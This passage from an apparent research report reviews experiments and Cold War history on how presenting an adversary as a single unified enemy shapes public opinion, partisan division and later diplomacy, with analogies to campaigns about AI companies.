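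None of the five studies measured support for policies such as sanctioning Russia or arming Ukraine. A person could dislike Russians without favouring either measure, or favour both while feeling sorry for ordinary Russians. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad disapproval of a people could help end a war if those people were responsible for it, but could also encourage xenophobia and hate crimes. A campaigner who relied only on the finding that naming a country makes people more hostile might gain no additional support for any policy.

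The experiments also do not compare one enemy with many. "Russia" and "Putin" each name a single agent, though "Russia" seems to spread the blame over more people. In the fifth study, naming Russia worsened the image of Russians but had no significant effect on the image of Putin. By analogy, attacking an AI company's chief executive might damage the executive's reputation as much as attacking the whole company would, without blaming its engineers, some of whom might be useful allies. But Putin's reputation may have had little room to fall because most people already knew and disliked him, which is not true of most executives.

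### Audiences who like the actor

Most participants in experiments on Russia are hostile to it from the start. Even after reading only about Putin, the Americans in the second study had a negative impression of Russians on average. The European Union is a more useful case for testing the effect of apparent unity when opinions differ, because some Americans regard it as an ally and others as something closer to an enemy.

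*The Perception of the Other in International Relations* reports two experiments in which Castano, Sacchi and Gries varied how unified the EU appeared, using a different method in each, and asked Americans how harmful its actions were. Apparent unity amplified existing opinions, and a more unified EU seemed more threatening only to those who already saw it as an enemy.

An average can hide this pattern. Suppose that 60% of an audience distrusts AI companies and 40% admires them. If describing the companies as one bloc raises the first group's rating of the danger by 5 points and lowers the second group's by 5, the average changes by:

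0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1

A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that unity hardly matters, even though everyone's opinion had shifted. If the two groups were the same size, the average wouldn't change at all. The numbers are invented, but they show why researchers testing unified framing should first ask people what they think of the actor, then report results separately for those who like it and those who don't. They also show why Altier and Kane's finding about adversaries may not apply to companies whose products many people use and enjoy.

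### Whether a common enemy unites a divided public

Campaigners might accept a small effect on the average person if a single enemy united political opponents. Many scholars and commentators have argued that the Soviet Union united Americans in this way, and some expect China to do the same. The evidence comes mostly from comparing a threat with no threat, not a unified description with a fragmented one, but it is relevant to whether a common enemy would hold a coalition together.

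In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Myrick points out two problems with the usual argument. Scholars have used the Soviet case both to develop the theory and to test it, and the end of the Cold War coincided with other changes that drove the parties apart, such as the southern states' shift to the Republicans. Myrick therefore studied reactions to particular crises instead of comparing whole eras.

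Myrick studied speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some point triggered a security crisis for the United States. She trained a computer program to guess a speaker's party from the words in a speech. The program would be right 50% of the time if the parties talked about a country in the same way, and always right if they talked about it in completely different ways. In 2015 and 2016, for example, "billion" was one of the words most typical of Republican speeches on Iran, because Republicans were attacking the Obama administration for sending Iran $1.7 billion in cash that originated in frozen assets.

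During a crisis with a given country, the program's accuracy was about one percentage point lower than at other times. This difference disappeared when Myrick compared countries within the same session of Congress. The unifying effect seems to have come from a few crises before 1940. More recent crises have, if anything, coincided with slightly larger differences between the parties.

A second study used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to track the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. The gap narrowed during crises, but by the next survey, typically a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Crises that led to violence may have had a more lasting effect. Election years widened the gap considerably more than crises narrowed it. The September 11 attacks in 2001 brought the parties together for a time, but within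 two years the approval gap and the differences between the parties' speech in Congress had both reached their highest levels up to then.

Myrick's third study was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read a summary of a real intelligence report, which warned that China was expanding its military and economic influence, was spying on Americans and could launch cyberattacks on power grids. Myrick attributed the report either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Some versions added that an "ideological battle" with China would threaten democracy and human rights around the world.

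Whether people agreed that China was a threat depended heavily on the messenger. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was smallest among people who read the experts' version. It was about three times as large in the control group and six times as large among people who read the version attributed to Trump, because that version made Republicans more worried but not Democrats. Attributing the report to Trump also widened the partisan gap in support for using military force by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. The experts' version brought the parties closer on how threatening China was, but not on how to respond.

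Neither version significantly improved Americans' feelings toward the other party. In the control group, people rated their own party 53 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale. The reports reduced that gap by only one to three points, which could easily be due to chance. The ideological version presented a list of separate Chinese activities as part of a single struggle over values, but it reduced hostility between the parties no more than the plain list did.

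Researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version that attributed the warning to the Biden administration. The messenger mattered much less this time. Every version of the warning increased support in both parties for measures such as higher military spending and less trade with China. Weak evidence suggested that Trump's version widened the gap between the parties on military spending. The warnings still did not reduce hostility between the parties on any of four measures.

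The most likely explanation for the difference is that the parties had come to agree about China. By 2023 both Democrats and Republicans already saw it as a greater threat than they had in 2019, so people had less reason to reject a warning from the other side. Using a partisan messenger therefore seems riskiest while opinion on a threat is still forming. Another experiment reduced hostility between the parties by combining a vivid account of the Chinese threat with information that leaders of both parties agreed about it. The evidence of agreement may have mattered as much as the threat.

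For a third experiment, reported in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats between October 2019 and January 2020. The crisis interrupted the experiment. Participants read one of three Reuters articles, about ancient drawings in South Africa, Fourth of July celebrations, or a joint effort by Russia, Iran and China to attack American interests. They then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college, and could earn more by being accurate. Next they saw an estimate that appeared to come from a member of the other party but came from a bot, and was always about 50 percentage points away from their own. The researchers measured how far participants moved their estimates towards the bot's.

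Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less towards the supposed Democrat than those who had read about the drawings did. The articles made no significant difference to Democrats, and the Fourth of July article did not produce the same backlash among Republicans. In a survey afterwards, Republicans in the enemy group identified more strongly as American than the control group did, but they did not identify more with Democrats. Jahani and colleagues suspect that many of them saw Democrats as not fully part of the nation under attack, or even associated them with the enemy.

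On 3 January 2020, while the study was still running, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Republicans who took part after his death were even less willing to move towards the Democrat's estimate, whichever article they had read. This is consistent with the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because participants were not randomly assigned to take part before or after the killing. Republicans and Democrats were also arguing about the killing, so some of the reaction may have been to that argument rather than to Iran.

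Taking a hint about immigration statistics is also very different from signing a joint petition. The bot's estimates were so far off that ignoring them was often reasonable, although this was equally true for every group. The enemy article described three countries acting together, but no participants read about the same three as separate threats. Jahani and colleagues therefore show that a common enemy can fail to unite opponents, but not that describing the enemies separately would work better.

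### When the public has to accept a deal with the enemy

Campaigns against an adversary sometimes end in negotiation. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed an arms control treaty with it. Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, asked whether harsh language about an enemy makes the public less willing to accept cooperation later.

Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov in late 2018. All of them read that military and intelligence leaders wanted to cooperate with Iran to defeat the Islamic State, or ISIS, in Syria, and that a fictional senator had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a security briefing. In one version, the senator had said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, he had said that a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran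 Iran and that an agreement with it would be like one with the devil. Ghosn and Bayram also varied the senator's party.

When the senator was a Republican, average support for cooperation was 2.85 on a four-point scale after the plain refusal and 2.45 after the dehumanising language. The estimated share of people who strongly supported cooperation fell from 20% to 9%, and the share who strongly opposed it rose from 7% to 16%. When the senator was a Democrat, each share changed by only about four percentage points. Ghosn and Bayram suggest that people regard Republicans as tougher on security, so a Republican's description of an enemy creates more fear and mistrust.

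Both senators reversed their position, so people could not have objected to the second one merely because he had changed his mind, although his reversal was larger. However, his statement presented Iran's rulers as a single group with a single purpose, and also described them as evil and suggested that they would not keep their word. The last of these would be a sensible reason to oppose a deal even without any dehumanising language. The experiment therefore provides evidence about demonising an enemy, which goes further than calling an adversary unified.

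Most participants still supported working with Iran, so the language made cooperation harder but not impossible. It also reminded them of things Americans had heard about Iran for decades. A new insult about an actor with a less hostile reputation might be easier to forget, or it might have more effect because it is unfamiliar.

An AI campaign might spend a year telling its supporters that the leading AI companies are evil, and then need those supporters to back an agreement in which the same companies accept outside inspections. If the result carries over to AI, some supporters will reject the agreement because of the campaign's earlier message. A campaign for a complete ban has less to lose, since it doesn't expect to need the companies' cooperation.

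### Dangers with no government or people behind them

Companies are the part of the AI problem that most resembles a hostile state, because they have leaders who make decisions, employees who may disagree with them, and reputations that can suffer. People will probably blame a company's staff more when a message names the company than when it names the chief executive, just as they blamed Russians more when headlines named Russia. But the effect will likely differ in size, because Russia had just invaded its neighbour and the war filled the news, while many warnings about AI concern things that have not happened yet.

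The policies also differ in who is expected to suffer. Americans who support sanctions on another country expect foreigners to bear most of the hardship, while a strict limit on AI could take away products that respondents use or jobs in their own towns. Hostility towards an adversary may be more likely to make people approve of hurting it than to make them accept hardship themselves. Researchers could test this by asking about sanctions that would raise petrol prices at home.

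These experiments apply less directly to warnings about AI systems that escape human control. Altier and Kane's explanation depends on a population that seems to share its government's guilt. An AI system has no population, so there are no innocent citizens whom a more careful description would protect from blame or broad sanctions. Perceived unity might still make such systems seem more capable or deliberate, but that would be a different mechanism, which none of these experiments tested.

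A danger with no adversary can still divide people. Myrick notes that Republicans and Democrats soon disagreed about how dangerous COVID-19 was, how to behave and what the government should do. Some researchers have expected threats such as infectious disease to divide people less than threats such as border security, which need a politician to explain why they are frightening. A disease might also seem less divisive because nobody can accuse their political opponents of sympathising with a virus.

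A single culprit can also divide people if it harms some of them more than others. Many Americans thought Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election had helped Donald Trump, and Democrats came to see Russia as a much greater threat than Republicans did. Describing one AI company as the source of every danger from AI might produce a similar split if the company appeared to favour one party.

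## Selling containment to Americans as a fight against one communist enemy

The best-known attempt to win support for a policy by describing many conflicts as one began in February 1947. Officials wanted money for containment, the policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power, from a Congress whose new majority had promised to cut spending. Congress approved the money after President Truman presented a crisis in Greece and Turkey as part of a worldwide struggle between freedom and totalitarian rule. Unlike a survey experiment, this case shows what happened over many years, but it can't show what would have happened if Truman had described the crisis more narrowly.

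### The request for Greece and Turkey

On 21 February 1947 the British embassy warned the State Department that Britain could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece, which was fighting communist guerrillas, and Turkey, which was under pressure from Moscow. Greece alone would need about $250 million for the rest of the year. According to the Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014), nearly every official who considered the matter wanted the United States to take over the aid. General James Crain, a rare dissenter, preferred to withhold it and save American arms for a showdown with the Soviet Union.

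The public seemed less willing. In *Ideo-Affective Politics and the Construction of U.S. Foreign Policy*, Rosenberg (2017) notes that only 36% of Americans had approved of financial help for England a year earlier, and that Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1946 by promising lower taxes and smaller deficits. Truman told his cabinet on 7 March that the plan meant "the greatest selling job ever facing a President", according to the Truman Library's notes, *Cabinet Meeting, March 7, 1947* (1947).

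Truman had begun selling the policy on 27 February, when he invited congressional leaders to the White House. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and his colleague Joseph Jones later gave a dramatic account of the meeting. In it, Secretary of State George Marshall made a dry case for helping Greece, largely on humanitarian grounds, and the legislators barely reacted. Acheson then described communist pressure all over the world, compared the rivalry to that between Rome and Carthage, and left them shaken. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, supposedly advised Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people".

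Marshall and Acheson apparently both gave the legislators the broad message, so the meeting probably doesn't show a narrow message failing and a broad one succeeding with the same audience on the same morning. Marshall's text survives, and the Marshall Foundation quotes him saying that American interest in Greece was "by no means restricted to humanitarian or friendly impulses". He also warned that this could be the first of a series of crises that might extend Soviet domination to Europe, the Middle East and Asia. In notes from the next day, included in the State Department's *Report on the Meeting of the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee Subcommittee*, officials even attribute the comparison with ancient history to Marshall. Acheson may just have been the livelier speaker.

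It is also doubtful that Vandenberg gave his famous advice. Rosenberg cites the historian Denise Bostdorff, who could trace the quotation only to a book published in 1956, and Vandenberg did not record it in his private papers. But according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, the legislators did agree to support the aid on the condition that Truman stress the severity of the crisis to Congress and the public.

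### How a Greek emergency became a worldwide struggle

Officials still had to decide what to call the conflict. Francis Russell, who ran the State Department's public affairs office, lists the options in *Memorandum on Genesis of President Truman’s March 12 Speech* (1947) as a conflict between the United States and Russia, between free enterprise and socialism, or between capitalism and communism. Admiral William Leahy favoured "Communism or free enterprise" in the cabinet discussion. Russell's committee chose to present the conflict as one between free and totalitarian government. This was probably the safest choice, since Marshall was about to negotiate with the Soviets in Moscow, and a campaign against socialism would have offended the Labour government in Britain.

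The drafts grew broader within a week. The 4 March draft opened with a problem of American national security and Britain's coming withdrawal from Greece. By 10 March, the speech opened with the gravity of the world situation and presented Greece and Turkey as one phase of it. The department also had a narrow draft from George Kennan, the diplomat who had done most to shape American thinking about the Soviet Union. Russell describes it as confined largely to the needs of the Greek people.

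On 12 March, in his *Special Message to the Congress on Greece and Turkey* (1947), Truman asked for $400 million and said that nearly every nation had to choose between two ways of life, one based on the will of the majority and the other on terror and oppression. He said American policy must be to "support free peoples who are resisting attempted subjugation", a commitment that became known as the Truman Doctrine.

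Truman did not mention the Soviet Union or Russia in the speech, and used the word "Communists" only once. Newspapers still took it as a challenge to Moscow. Rosenberg thinks much of the speech's force came from its contrast with Truman's earlier statements. In 626 earlier statements, speeches and news conferences, he had often talked about peace and usually given the Soviets the benefit of the doubt. The words "free" and "freedom" were not among the 250 he used most. In this speech he said "free" 14 times and "freedom" ten times, but "peace" and "peaceful" only five times in total.

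Truman used a linked framing, attributing troubles in Greece, Turkey, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria to one cause. His request was small and specific, a single aid programme for two countries. The gap between this limited request and the almost unlimited principle behind it worried several of his officials. Kennan objected to the "two ways of life" and to the open-ended commitment. George Elsey, a White House aide, said the Soviets had done nothing recently to justify an "All-out" speech. He feared that it would divide an unprepared public, and proposed building up to it through a series of smaller speeches. Marshall and his adviser Charles Bohlen received the text in Paris and protested that the rhetoric was too strong, but were told that Congress would not act without it.

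Congress did act. The Senate approved the aid by 67 votes to 23 in April, and the House by 287 to 107 in May.

### What the polls before and after the speech show

Gallup's *Truman Doctrine Earned Public Kudos* (2017) reports that within days, 75% of Americans knew about Truman's proposal to aid Greece and Turkey, and 85% did by the end of March. His approval rating rose from 48% in January to 63% in late March. Support for the policy was weaker. Among people who knew about the speech, 56% favoured aid to Greece and 49% favoured aid to Turkey. Most opposed sending military advisers to either country, and 63% wanted to hand the whole problem to the United Nations.

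Kernell (1976), in *The Truman Doctrine Speech*, reanalyzed the original survey data to test what the speech had accomplished. The clearest change was in the share of Americans who named a foreign problem as the most important one facing the country. It rose from 22% in December 1946 to 54% in late March 1947. It was still 47% in July but fell to 28% in September, so most of the gain had disappeared within six months.

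Kernell doubts that the speech had much to do with the rise in Truman's approval rating. The rating was 27% in October 1946 and had improved every month since, and the increase between January and March continued at almost the same rate.

Kernell then examined whether anticommunism had won support for the aid. If it had, the people most hostile to communism should have favoured the aid most. The poll asked whether the law should ban the American Communist Party. Of those who wanted a ban, 57.6% favoured aid to Greece, compared with 55.6% of those who did not. For Turkey the figures were 48.1% and 44.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People's opinion of Truman mattered far more. Of those who approved of his performance, 57% favoured aid to Greece, compared with 33% of those who disapproved. Kernell concluded that Americans had mostly followed a president they trusted on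 an unfamiliar issue, and had not acted out of a general fear of communism.

Kernell's test is the most careful available, but it is inconclusive. The poll had no question about the foreign threat, and someone might tolerate a small communist party in Chicago and still be terrified of Stalin. Some people may also have come to think better of Truman because they liked the aid. Pollsters asked about the aid only after the speech, and asked only people who had heard of it, so Kernell could not compare their answers with earlier opinion or with the views of people who had not heard of the speech.

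Truman had presented Greece and Turkey as fronts in the same struggle, yet people were more willing to help the country in greater trouble. This gap is a hint that listeners did not fully accept the idea of a single struggle. Support differed less between parties than between countries. According to Rosenberg, 56% of Democrats and the same share of Republicans favoured aid to Greece.

A narrower speech might have been enough. That month, 58% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted a strong stand in European affairs, and Truman won by 44 votes in the Senate and 180 in the House. Congressional leaders had also promised their support before the speech. However, they did so on the condition that Truman make the crisis sound grave, and foreign aid had struggled when he spoke mainly of hunger and reconstruction. The broad message probably helped by making people pay attention. Officials believed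 it was necessary, but this was never tested because Truman didn't deliver Kennan's draft.

### What officials believed in private

Marc Selverstone's book *Constructing the Monolith* (2009) traces the idea of a "Communist monolith". A University of Virginia summary (2009) describes this as the belief that all communists, whatever their country or programme, were essentially tools of the Kremlin. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in the 1980s that American statesmen never believed this. If he was right, their public language was threat inflation, because it described the enemy as more united than they thought it was.

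Selverstone's evidence makes that hard to accept. Neal Ascherson, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, describes officials who disagreed with one another and changed their minds. Some believed in the monolith all the time and some only part of the time, while others thought it was useful propaganda but privately expected divisions among communists. Two officials could therefore give the same warning, one sincerely and the other exaggerating. Clark Clifford, the White House counsel who strengthened the wording of the 1947 speech, seems to have been sincere. He told Elsey that the speech was the opening gun in a campaign to make people realise that the war was not yet over. Some thirty years later he conceded that the rhetoric had perhaps been overheated.

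In his 1946 "Long Telegram" from Moscow, Kennan had himself described an "underground operating directorate of world Communism". A year later, he disliked a promise that seemed to invite any country with problems to ask for American money. Much of the evidence for his objections comes from memoirs, and a 2009 article by Robert Frazier suggests that he may have protested less firmly at the time than he and others remembered. But Russell's memorandum, written five days after the speech, confirms that Kennan had proposed something narrower.

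Kennan gained a better argument in June 1948, when the Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties, expelled Yugoslavia after its leader, Josip Broz Tito, quarrelled with Stalin. The expulsion showed that a country could be communist without obeying Moscow. Kennan and Bohlen considered this the most important development in communist affairs since 1945. It encouraged a wedge strategy, a policy of treating opponents differently in order to divide them. The United States gave Tito enough economic aid to save his country from ruin, and some officials hoped that Mao Zedong, who was winning the civil war in China, would also break with Stalin.

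In a 1949 working paper, the American diplomats Ware Adams and John Paton Davies argued that a communist monolith did not yet exist, although the Soviets wanted to create one, and that American policy was discouraging splits by treating all communists alike. A communist government that expects the same hostility whether or not it obeys Moscow has less to gain by disobeying. They concluded that the United States should oppose Russian imperialism and distinguish it from communism as such.

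Officials mostly kept such ideas to themselves. According to the London Review of Books, they feared the reaction of a public already in a panic about communism, and never tried to sell the wedge strategy to it. The unified framing conflicted most sharply with the policy here, because the strategy depended on differences between communists that officials denied in public.

It is less clear that the message made the wedge strategy fail. Washington still helped Tito. Attempts to lure other communist governments away with economic benefits failed, and Mao loudly declared his loyalty to Moscow. Selverstone criticises the wedge strategists for basing their theory on Yugoslavia alone. China and the Soviet Union did fall out, and their quarrel was public by 1960, but nobody can say whether more careful American speeches would have caused the split sooner.

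### Why Truman had to pay for a cause he thought lost

Truman's cabinet saw a problem with China before he gave the speech. On 7 March 1947, Interior Secretary Julius Krug said that pulling out of China conflicted with going into Greece. Acheson answered that the fundamentals were the same but the "incidences" were different. Truman said that the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek would not fight, and that helping him would be like "pouring sand in a rat hole". These were practical reasons to treat the two countries differently, but the principle Truman announced five days later made no exception for allies who were likely to lose.

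Republicans asked why Truman, who had promised to support free peoples, was doing so little for the Chinese Nationalists. In a 2025 paper on threat politics, Rosenberg writes that Truman approved money for Chiang in 1948 to protect his programme for rebuilding Europe, although he still expected the money to be wasted. The State Department's planners recommended giving the minimum that would satisfy American public opinion.

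Thomas Christensen built a general theory on this case in *Useful Adversaries* (1996). In his theory, leaders see a serious long-term threat and want an expensive strategy to meet it, but voters do not yet feel the danger and resist the cost. The leaders may then take a harder line in a lesser conflict than they otherwise would, because that conflict is easier to understand or because restraint there would make their case for the main strategy look hypocritical. They do this to get the main strategy funded, unlike leaders who start a "diversionary" conflict to distract people from trouble at home. For Truman, the main strategy was in Europe and the lesser conflict was with the Chinese communists.

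Selling containment this way could have serious consequences. Christensen argues that Washington's refusal to recognise Mao's government, together with its protection of Chiang on Taiwan from June 1950, made it harder to avoid the war between American and Chinese troops in Korea later that year. The problem also arises outside democracies. Christensen applied the same theory to Mao, who provoked a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait in 1958 while demanding enormous sacrifices from the Chinese population.

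The theory depends on voters or legislators punishing inconsistency, but pressure from the China lobby could also explain the American case. The lobby, made up of Chiang's powerful friends in Congress and the press, would have demanded money for him whatever Truman had said about Greece. Truman's speech gave them a good argument, but he might have had to support aid to Chiang to win their votes even without the speech.

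The money did not save the Nationalists, who fled to Taiwan in 1949. Acheson published a long official defence, the China White Paper, arguing that only a huge military intervention could have changed the outcome and that Americans would not have approved one. This had been the government's private view for years, but it sounded feeble to Americans who had heard for two years that communism had to be stopped everywhere. Critics demanded to know who had "lost China". In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy began accusing the State Department of sheltering communists. Davies, the co-author of the 1949 paper on dividing the communists, lost his job in 1954 after repeated loyalty investigations.

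Rosenberg follows the effect into the 1960s, when the memory of that political disaster weighed heavily on President Lyndon Johnson as he decided to keep fighting in Vietnam. Johnson did not want to be the Democrat who lost another country to communism. That fear was one of several influences on his decision, and it came from the whole argument over China, not from a single speech.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

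By the spring of 1950, some officials wanted far more than aid programmes. NSC-68, a secret policy paper that Paul Nitze's staff at the State Department prepared for the National Security Council, called for a rapid military build-up. It described a single struggle in which "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". If that is true, every country is important enough to defend, and Acheson's distinctions between Greece and China no longer hold.

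Acheson toured the country making the public case for this policy, and he defended his approach in his memoirs, *Present at the Creation*. He guessed that an ordinary citizen with a job and a family might spend ten minutes a day thinking about the outside world, so an official had to leave out qualifications and nuance. If he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth", he wrote, they were doing what most educators do. Acheson was discussing the campaign around NSC-68, though writers often attach the phrase to the 1947 speech.

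Acheson had a point about the public's limited attention. But unlike a teacher, who can correct a simplification in the next lesson, he had opponents with strong reasons to stop him from correcting his. When he tried to explain in 1949 that China was a special case, he was adding back a qualification he had left out in 1947.

Truman did not adopt NSC-68 at once, because he was still trying to limit the budget. Then, in June 1950, North Korea invaded South Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had judged in 1947 that the peninsula was of little strategic interest, but Truman now called Korea "the Greece of the Far East" and sent troops almost immediately. Within three years of the invasion, American defence spending had more than tripled.

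In the 2017 thesis, Rosenberg treats this as the last of three stages. The administration deliberately raised public emotion in 1947, tried and failed to calm it in 1949, and had come to share it by 1950. By then, the description officials had chosen for its effect on other people was shaping their own decisions.

This is plausible, but an open invasion of one country by another would have alarmed Washington under almost any description of the communist threat. Many people took the invasion as proof that communist countries acted as one enemy, and they were partly right, since Stalin was later found to have approved the attack. It had been a mistake to see Yugoslavia as part of a single enemy, and it would be a mistake with China, but it was a reasonable way to understand who backed North Korea.

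### How much the message caused

The Korean War was the last of several shocks. In February 1948, 33% of Americans named a foreign problem as the most important, well below the share after Truman's speech. Late that month communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and about five weeks later Congress passed the Marshall Plan for European recovery. The Soviets blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 and tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A historian who credits the unified message with the consensus of the 1950s has to explain why interest faded when there was only the message, and why the biggest increase in spending followed the invasion of South Korea.

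The effects of events and messages are hard to separate because officials used the events in their messages. In March 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, sent a telegram warning that war might come suddenly. The History News Network quotes his later explanation that the army was having trouble bringing back the draft and had asked for a strong message to use in congressional testimony. That month, the United States was still selling combat planes and engine parts to the Soviet Union. Funds for buying aircraft rose by 57%. The historian Frank Kofsky concludes that the government fabricated the war scare, but Robert Ferrell rejects his evidence and thinks Truman was truly frightened.

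The link to McCarthyism is weaker than many historians of the 1960s and 1970s claimed. Richard Freeland argued in 1972 that Truman's speech and the government's later propaganda created the climate in which McCarthy flourished. Kernell found little sign of this two weeks after the speech. Sixty per cent of Americans wanted to ban the Communist Party, but among people with similar education and voting habits, those who had heard about the speech were generally no keener on a ban than those who had not. The exception was non-voters with little schooling, where 85% of those who had heard about the speech supported a ban, compared with 80% of those who had not, but these groups were small. The share of Americans who would bar communists from civil service jobs fell from 69% in July 1946 to 62% in March 1947.

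A poll taken after two weeks cannot rule out a slower effect. In Rosenberg's account, the damage came when opponents turned Truman's logic against him, which took years and depended on the defeat in China. Some of Truman's actions might also have mattered more than his words, such as the loyalty checks on federal employees that he ordered within two weeks of the speech.

The consensus may have been briefer than people remember. The political scientist Ronald Krebs studied newspaper editorials and concluded that it did not form until 1953 and began to break up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Rosenberg objects that editorials show what opinion leaders thought, not what the public believed. But if Krebs is roughly right, the consensus formed six years after the speech that supposedly created it and lasted about a decade. That would fit Myrick's finding that security crises since 1940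 have done little to bring the parties together.

### The benefits and costs of appealing to a threat

In the 2025 paper, Rosenberg generalizes from cases like this one to list five possible benefits and five possible drawbacks of stressing an outside threat. A leader who does so may unite the country, win approval for measures against the threat, pass other measures by linking them to it, gain votes by looking tough, and signal resolve to allies and enemies. The drawbacks are that the unity may be brief or harmful, hostility may spread to innocent people and erode civil liberties, leaders may become trapped by their own warnings, some policies may become unthinkable, and partners and adversaries may become alarmed.

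Linking a domestic cause to the Soviet threat can win it much more support. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration and its allies in Congress passed a large education bill by calling it the National Defense Education Act. Its supporters wanted different things for American schools, but they could all vote for defence. Civil rights campaigners argued that segregation was damaging the United States in its contest with the Soviets. The Justice Department took up the argument in 1952, telling the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial discrimination supplied material for communist propaganda.

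Linking civil rights to the Cold War also limited what campaigners could ask for, because a movement that uses a threat to justify one demand may make its other demands look like part of that threat. Legal segregation embarrassed the country abroad, so ending it counted as helping to fight the Cold War. Achieving economic equality did not count, and opponents could portray people who demanded it as close to communists.

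Leaders also find it easier to alarm the public than to calm it. Voters usually punish a politician who underestimates a danger more than one who exaggerates it, and an agency created to fight a threat has little reason to say that the threat has shrunk. One exception came in 2012, when Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical foe. The remark hurt Romney because he seemed to be overlooking terrorism.

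Most of these drawbacks could follow from any frightening message, whether it concerned one enemy or several. Entrapment depends more on presenting the danger as a single enemy. If Truman had spoken only about Greece, critics could still have attacked his China policy, but they could not have accused him of breaking his own rule. A speaker who says every case belongs to the same struggle gains support from people who care about any of them, but then has to explain each case in which he does nothing.

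### When the danger is to an abstract order

Recent American leaders have tried to unite several foreign policy problems without relying on a single enemy. President Joe Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy described China and Russia as challenging a "rules-based order". Landrum, Metcalf and Posey argued in 2025 that this theme failed to resonate with the public. They think that a good strategic story has to make causal sense and fit what people already know, and that few Americans could see how the rules-based order affected their own safety.

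To measure resonance with the public, Landrum and colleagues counted words associated with seven themes in the document and compared the counts with an April 2024 Pew poll in which 3,600 Americans rated 22 foreign policy goals. They classed a theme's resonance as low if fewer than half of respondents considered the matching goal a top priority. Words associated with the rules-based order appeared 52 times, but only 31% of respondents gave the matching goal top priority. Words associated with terrorism and transnational crime appeared 24 times, although 73% gave priority to preventing terrorism. The researchers recommend that future strategies say less about international rules and explain why mobilisation is necessary to protect the American homeland.

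That may be good advice, but their method cannot show that the phrase put anyone off. The 31% comes from a question about the United Nations, and a person can distrust the United Nations while thinking that countries should obey rules about borders. The poll measured which goals people considered important, which is closer to salience than to policy support. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that few Americans read the strategy, and they could not compare people who had heard its themes with people who had not. A government might also talk more about a goal because the public neglects it.

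The figures do not support naming an adversary either. Russia scored 50% and China 49%, below illegal drugs (64%) and weapons of mass destruction (63%), and well below terrorism. Artificial intelligence, which the strategy mentioned three times, scored 32%. People seem to have prioritised harms they could imagine reaching them at home, but they were rating goals, not reacting to messages. To test whether "rules-based order" loses support, a researcher would have to ask three randomly chosen groups about the same defence budget, telling the first that it would protect that order, telling the second that it would stop China, and giving the third no reason.

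## When allies accept or reject a shared picture of the threat

Foreign governments also hear how American leaders describe an enemy to voters at home. An ally that accepts such a description may be expected to join an embargo or a war, so agreeing has greater consequences for it than for a survey respondent. Researchers cannot randomly assign messages to foreign ministries, so the evidence comes from cases in which several governments heard much the same message and responded differently.

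### Britain and the communist monolith

Britain accepted much of Washington's picture of communism. After communists took power in Prague in 1948, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin warned of "the collapse of organised society over great stretches of the globe", and British troops later fought in Korea. But some British diplomats disliked how Truman had presented the threat. In the London Review of Books, Neal Ascherson quotes one of them, Gladwyn Jebb, on the president's "flat-footed Red Bogey approach". The Foreign Office asked its embassies whether each local communist party was a national movement or took orders from Moscow, but the replies offered little evidence that the parties were independent.

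American officials worried that their public was too frightened of communism, while British officials thought theirs was not frightened enough. A Foreign Office committee on Russia advised against attacking communism by name, because the word had a "vague attraction for many waverers". It also advised against insulting Stalin, whom many Britons remembered kindly as a wartime ally. Selverstone thinks the slogan "Red Fascism" convinced people in both countries, but Ascherson, who fought communist guerrillas in Malaya as a young marine, remembers seeing it only in a few Conservative newspapers. His memory is weak evidence about national opinion, but the committee's advice suggests that officials also doubted whether American anti-communist language would work in Britain.

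Britain recognised the People's Republic of China in January 1950, three months after Mao Zedong proclaimed it. The United States waited until 1979. According to Ascherson, the British always sensed that Mao would eventually reject Soviet leadership. They also had Hong Kong to protect and businesses in China to save, and India, a new member of the Commonwealth, had already recognised Mao's government. Beijing gave them little in return and did not exchange ambassadors with London until 1972.

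Trade with China led to an open break between the United States and its allies. The United States banned all trade with China during the Korean War, and from 1952 its allies kept a longer list of forbidden exports for China than for the Soviet Union. Officials called the roughly 200 extra items the "China differential". Britain abandoned the differential in May 1957, and most of the other participating countries soon followed. The British argued that the Soviets could buy the goods and pass them on to China, so the longer list mainly hurt British exporters. This was hard to answer if, as the Americans assumed, Moscow and Beijing were one enemy. President Eisenhower privately had doubts about the differential too.

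Washington sometimes took its harder line without believing that the communist bloc was a monolith. In *The Long Peace* (1987), Gaddis describes how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the British and French in December 1953 that the best way to divide China from the Soviet Union was to keep China under maximum pressure. The pressure would force Mao to ask Moscow for more help than it wanted to give. Ascherson doubts that anyone in Washington could have believed in such a "contorted wheeze", but Dulles seems to have believed it. The allies could therefore agree in private that the bloc might split, and still disagree about whether trade or isolation would split it sooner.

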